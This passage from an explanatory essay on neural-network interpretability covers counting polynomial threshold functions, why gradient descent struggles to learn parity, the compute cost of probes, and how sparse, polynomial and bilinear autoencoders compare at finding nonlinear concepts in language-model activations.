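Single products are also only the simplest polynomials. To count all the properties of *n* bits that have degree *d* or less, Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions, Hyperplane Arrangements, and Random Tensors*, studied the base-2 logarithm of their number, which is the number of bits it takes to specify one of them. They proved that for any fixed degree and large *n* it is close to

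*n* × (number of products of at most *d* bits)

so each monomial adds about *n* bits. This formula is also an upper limit for every *n*. For 100 basic features it gives:

| Degree at most | Monomials | Upper limit on the bits needed to specify one property |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 10,100 |
| 2 | 5,051 | 505,100 |
| 3 | 166,751 | 16,675,100 |

The upper limit comes from counting regions in the space of polynomials, as in the argument about random properties. For the lower limit, Baldi and Vershynin used the fact that there are at least as many regions as distinct intersections of the flat surfaces separating them. Almost any choice of slightly fewer than *m* surfaces has an intersection that no other choice shares. Each surface corresponds to one of the 2ⁿ inputs, so specifying one takes about *n* bits.

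Yuri Zuev had settled degree one in 1989, but for higher degrees the best earlier lower limit was too small by a factor of about *d* + 1. Anthony has since shown that the logarithm of the classical upper limit is accurate for every degree, with a relative error of at most about (ln *n*)²/*n*. That logarithm is slightly lower than the simple formula above. The number of bits per monomial falls as the degree rises. Near degree *n*/2, where almost every property becomes possible, about half of the 2ⁿ monomials are available to specify 2ⁿ answers, so there are about two bits per monomial.

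The extra coefficients that make a probe more expressive also give it more room to memorise arbitrary data. *On Properties of Networks of Neuron-Like Elements* (Baldi and Venkatesh, 1988) proves that a memory built from *n* threshold units of degree *d* can hold at most 2 × (*n* choose *d*) arbitrary patterns. This limit also grows like *n*ᵈ.

### Why gradient descent struggles with an unknown parity

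Gradient descent avoids checking combinations one by one, but it needs a hint about which way to go, and an unknown parity provides almost none. Take *d* bits written as ±1, and let the label *y* be the product of an unknown subset of them. If a model's output is *f* and its error is ½(*f* − *y*)², the gradient for one weight is

average of *f* *f*′ − average of *y* *f*′

where *f*′ is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. Only the second term depends on which subset is correct, and it measures the correlation between *f*′ and the unknown parity.

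Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squared correlations of *f*′ with all the parities therefore sum to at most the average of *f*′². There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 bits out of 100, so for a typical choice the useful part of the gradient is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ times the size of *f*′. This is far below the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic, so the gradient looks the same whichever subset is correct.

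Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, turned this into a theorem for finite training sets. When the number of relevant bits is proportional to *d*, a method that sees only slightly inaccurate gradients can't solve the problem in any number of steps that grows polynomially with *d*. (The proof allows the inaccuracies to be chosen in the least helpful way.)

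The difficulty comes from the method rather than the data. With bits written as 0 and 1, each labelled example is a linear equation modulo 2. If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination finds the subset from a number of examples proportional to *d*, in about *d*³ steps. Intermediate labels also remove the difficulty. When Kim and Suzuki gave a one-layer transformer the correct parities of pairs, then of pairs of pairs, and so on, it learned the whole parity in a single gradient update.

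Products of two or three features are much easier to learn, because there are far fewer candidates and the gradient signal is correspondingly stronger. A polynomial probe avoids the search by fitting a weight for every product, but a network has to find the right product during training. It is therefore unlikely to have learned a large parity unless some of the smaller parities were useful by themselves.

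### The cost of running the probes

A trained probe still has to run on every input. Llama-3.1-8B performs about eight billion multiplications for each token. A thousand linear probes, each reading 4,096 coordinates, would add about four million more, or 0.05%. A thousand full quadratic probes would add more than eight billion, doubling the total. A thousand degree-five polynomials of rank 64 would add about one billion, and stopping early on easy inputs would reduce this further.

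Concepts take much less computation to monitor when they share basic features. Computing 10,000 features with linear probes takes 41 million multiplications, half a percent of the model's computation. Each XOR of two of these features takes only one more multiplication. Running high-degree probes therefore takes little computation once someone has found which features to multiply.

### What a sparse autoencoder can find

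Sparse autoencoders are the most common tool for finding concepts without labels. For an activation *h*, a typical one computes the strength of each feature as

*z*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ)

and then rebuilds *h* by adding up the features' directions in proportion to these strengths. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction with few active features. Feature *i* is on exactly when *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ is positive, which is the rule for a linear probe. Each feature can therefore detect only a concept of degree one, although nobody had to choose the concept in advance.

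*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes this point for two common types, ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders. A third type, TopK, keeps only the *k* largest feature strengths, so whether a feature is on also depends on the other features' strengths. The region where a feature is on can therefore have several flat sides, which lets TopK separate some concepts that a single plane can't. But TopK uses the same number of features for every input, even though some concepts may need more dimensions than others.

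Several linear features can together describe a nonlinear concept. On the axis that stores both "food" and "country" in BlueDot's puzzle, one feature might detect texts far to the left and another might detect texts far to the right. "Country" would then be true when both features are off. Someone who inspected the features one at a time would miss this concept.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports this kind of fragmentation, with many narrow, overlapping features covering different parts of one curved shape. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), combining several features of a ReLU autoencoder identified 13 of 15 image classes and review ratings better than any single ReLU feature did. But a single feature from a TopK autoencoder gave the best overall result for 12 of the 15. The need for several features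 can therefore depend as much on the choice of autoencoder as on the shape of the concept.

Sparse autoencoders also miss concepts that are linear. Shi and colleagues describe tests on a network trained on chess games, where the true state of the board is known. On a measure of how well individual features identified properties of the board, the best autoencoder scored 0.48 and linear probes scored 0.98. An autoencoder's failure to find a concept is therefore only weak evidence that the concept has a high degree.

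### PolySAE puts the products in the decoder

PolySAE, the autoencoder with products of features that Koromilas and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, keeps the usual encoder and rebuilds the activation as

*ĥ* = constant + Σ *z*ᵢ*a*ᵢ + λ₂ Σ *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ*b*ᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ*z*ₖ*c*ᵢⱼₖ

Here *a*ᵢ is the direction for one feature, *b*ᵢⱼ for a pair and *c*ᵢⱼₖ for a triple. Storing a separate direction for every pair would be impractical, so all the products use the same set of about 64 learned combinations of features. On GPT-2 small this adds only about 3% to the number of parameters.

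The products help with the search problem. Only 292,361 of the roughly 50 million pairs formed by the 10,000 most active features had a non-negligible weight. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 pairs for how well their combined effect matched the two features' combined meaning, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. Ratings of random pairs would show how lenient these scores are. The weights were barely correlated with how often two features occurred together (0.06), so PolySAE did more than list common pairs.

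Koromilas and colleagues trained three types of autoencoder on each of four language models, with and without the products. They then tested how well the single most informative feature predicted the labels in six classification tasks. PolySAE raised F1 by an average of about eight percentage points, with little change in reconstruction error. They also reported how much F1 rose when the classifier could use five features instead of one. Adding these gains and averaging over the three types gives:

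| Language model | One feature, ordinary | One feature, PolySAE | Five features, ordinary | Five features, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 87.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

With five features, the average advantage falls from 8.3 points to 5.5, and it almost disappears on Gemma, the largest of the four models. So the benefit comes partly from PolySAE concentrating into one feature the information that an ordinary autoencoder spreads over several. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the products absorb variation due to context, leaving individual features cleaner.

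PolySAE still cannot detect a concept of high degree in the activations, because its encoder is linear. If the layer adds a direction for "Starbucks" when "star" and "coffee" are both present, a product in PolySAE can represent that direction, but a linear probe can read it too. If the layer stored a concept like "country" as a distance from the centre, no feature in the encoder would respond to that concept alone.

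### Quadratic features without labels

A bilinear autoencoder computes the products in the encoder instead. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), each feature is a quadratic function of the activation, such as (*w* · *h*)² or a weighted sum of such squares. The autoencoder reconstructs the table of all products of two coordinates rather than the activation itself. This table has *d*² entries, but a kernel trick avoids writing them out. A single quadratic feature can separate the middle of an axis from its two ends, as "country" requires.

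Dooms and colleagues found that in Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, features that combined several squares gave more accurate reconstructions than single squares. At the layer they examined most closely, most combined features needed few dimensions, but some needed many more. The researchers conclude that the dominant concepts are often approximately linear, while the geometry around them is not. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, also found that most concepts looked linear.

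These results don't show what share of concepts have degree two, because a squared projection can also respond to a linear concept, and better reconstruction doesn't show that a linear probe would fail. Like the bilinear probe for harmful prompts, these features can't distinguish *h* from −*h*. Autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties shared only 15–50% of their individual features, although their subspaces usually matched closely. Nobody has tested whether changing these features changes the model's output.

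### How many features a layer can hold

Whether networks need higher degrees depends partly on how many concepts they can store linearly. Garg and colleagues studied how many dimensions are needed to store *m* features, with at most *k* active at once, so that a linear readout of every feature is accurate to within ε for every possible input. A number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m* / ε² is enough. For fixed ε, this is close to the minimum, which is at least about (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*).

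The construction gives each feature a random direction. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If the overlap between every two directions is below ε/*k*, the interference from *k* active features adds up to less than ε. With four active features and an error below ½, the formula gives about 3,600 dimensions for a million features. Doubling the number of features takes 177 more dimensions, so the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its width.

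The number of active features is much more restrictive. With 64 active at once, as in PolySAE, the same formula requires more than 900,000 dimensions. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a threshold and an activation function to each readout doesn't help much. Scaling up the activation doesn't either, because this magnifies the signal and the interference equally, as *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out.

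But this requirement covers every combination of active features, including the least favourable. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proved that if the active features are chosen at random, a linear readout followed by a ReLU can usually identify them even when their number is of order *d*/log *m*. For a million features (*m*) in 4,096 dimensions (*d*), that is about 300, ignoring constant factors.

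This leaves room for a layer to represent a great many concepts linearly, but probably not every combination of them. If 64 out of 10,000 features are active, so are 2,016 of the roughly 50 million pairs. By the same rule, a layer of 4,096 dimensions could handle only about 230 active pairs. The comparison is rough, since active pairs overlap and are far from a random set.

### Are low degrees enough?

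One view is that the concepts worth detecting nearly always have a low degree. The next layer can use a linear feature in one step, so training should tend to produce linear features where they are useful. Linear probes do nearly as well as more flexible ones on inflection, elements of Python and harmful prompts. In Othello-GPT, an apparently nonlinear concept turned out to be the product of two simpler ones. Large parities are also hard to learn, so networks are unlikely to contain many useful ones.

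Alternatively, linear tools may miss an unknown share of what networks represent, and the apparent success of linear probes may partly reflect which concepts researchers have tested. Researchers usually test named concepts, and the most common tool for finding unnamed ones has a linear encoder. Direct evidence for nonlinear concepts includes the circular representations of weekdays and months, and the long tail of complicated features in bilinear autoencoders. The clearest example, "country", was almost certainly planted, but it still shows that a network can use a concept that linear probes can't detect.

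There is strong evidence that the concepts a network needs for its next few steps of computation have low degree, but only weak evidence for other concepts. Linear probes can read some XORs in language models, which shows that some combinations become linear, but not that all the important ones do. The storage results prove that a linear arrangement exists, but training may not find it.

Researchers could estimate the missing share by listing many concepts before probing for any of them, then measuring how probe accuracy changes with degree for each one. This would cover only concepts with names. For unnamed ones, they could train linear and bilinear autoencoders on the same layer, label what the bilinear features respond to, and count how many of those labels a linear probe fails to predict.
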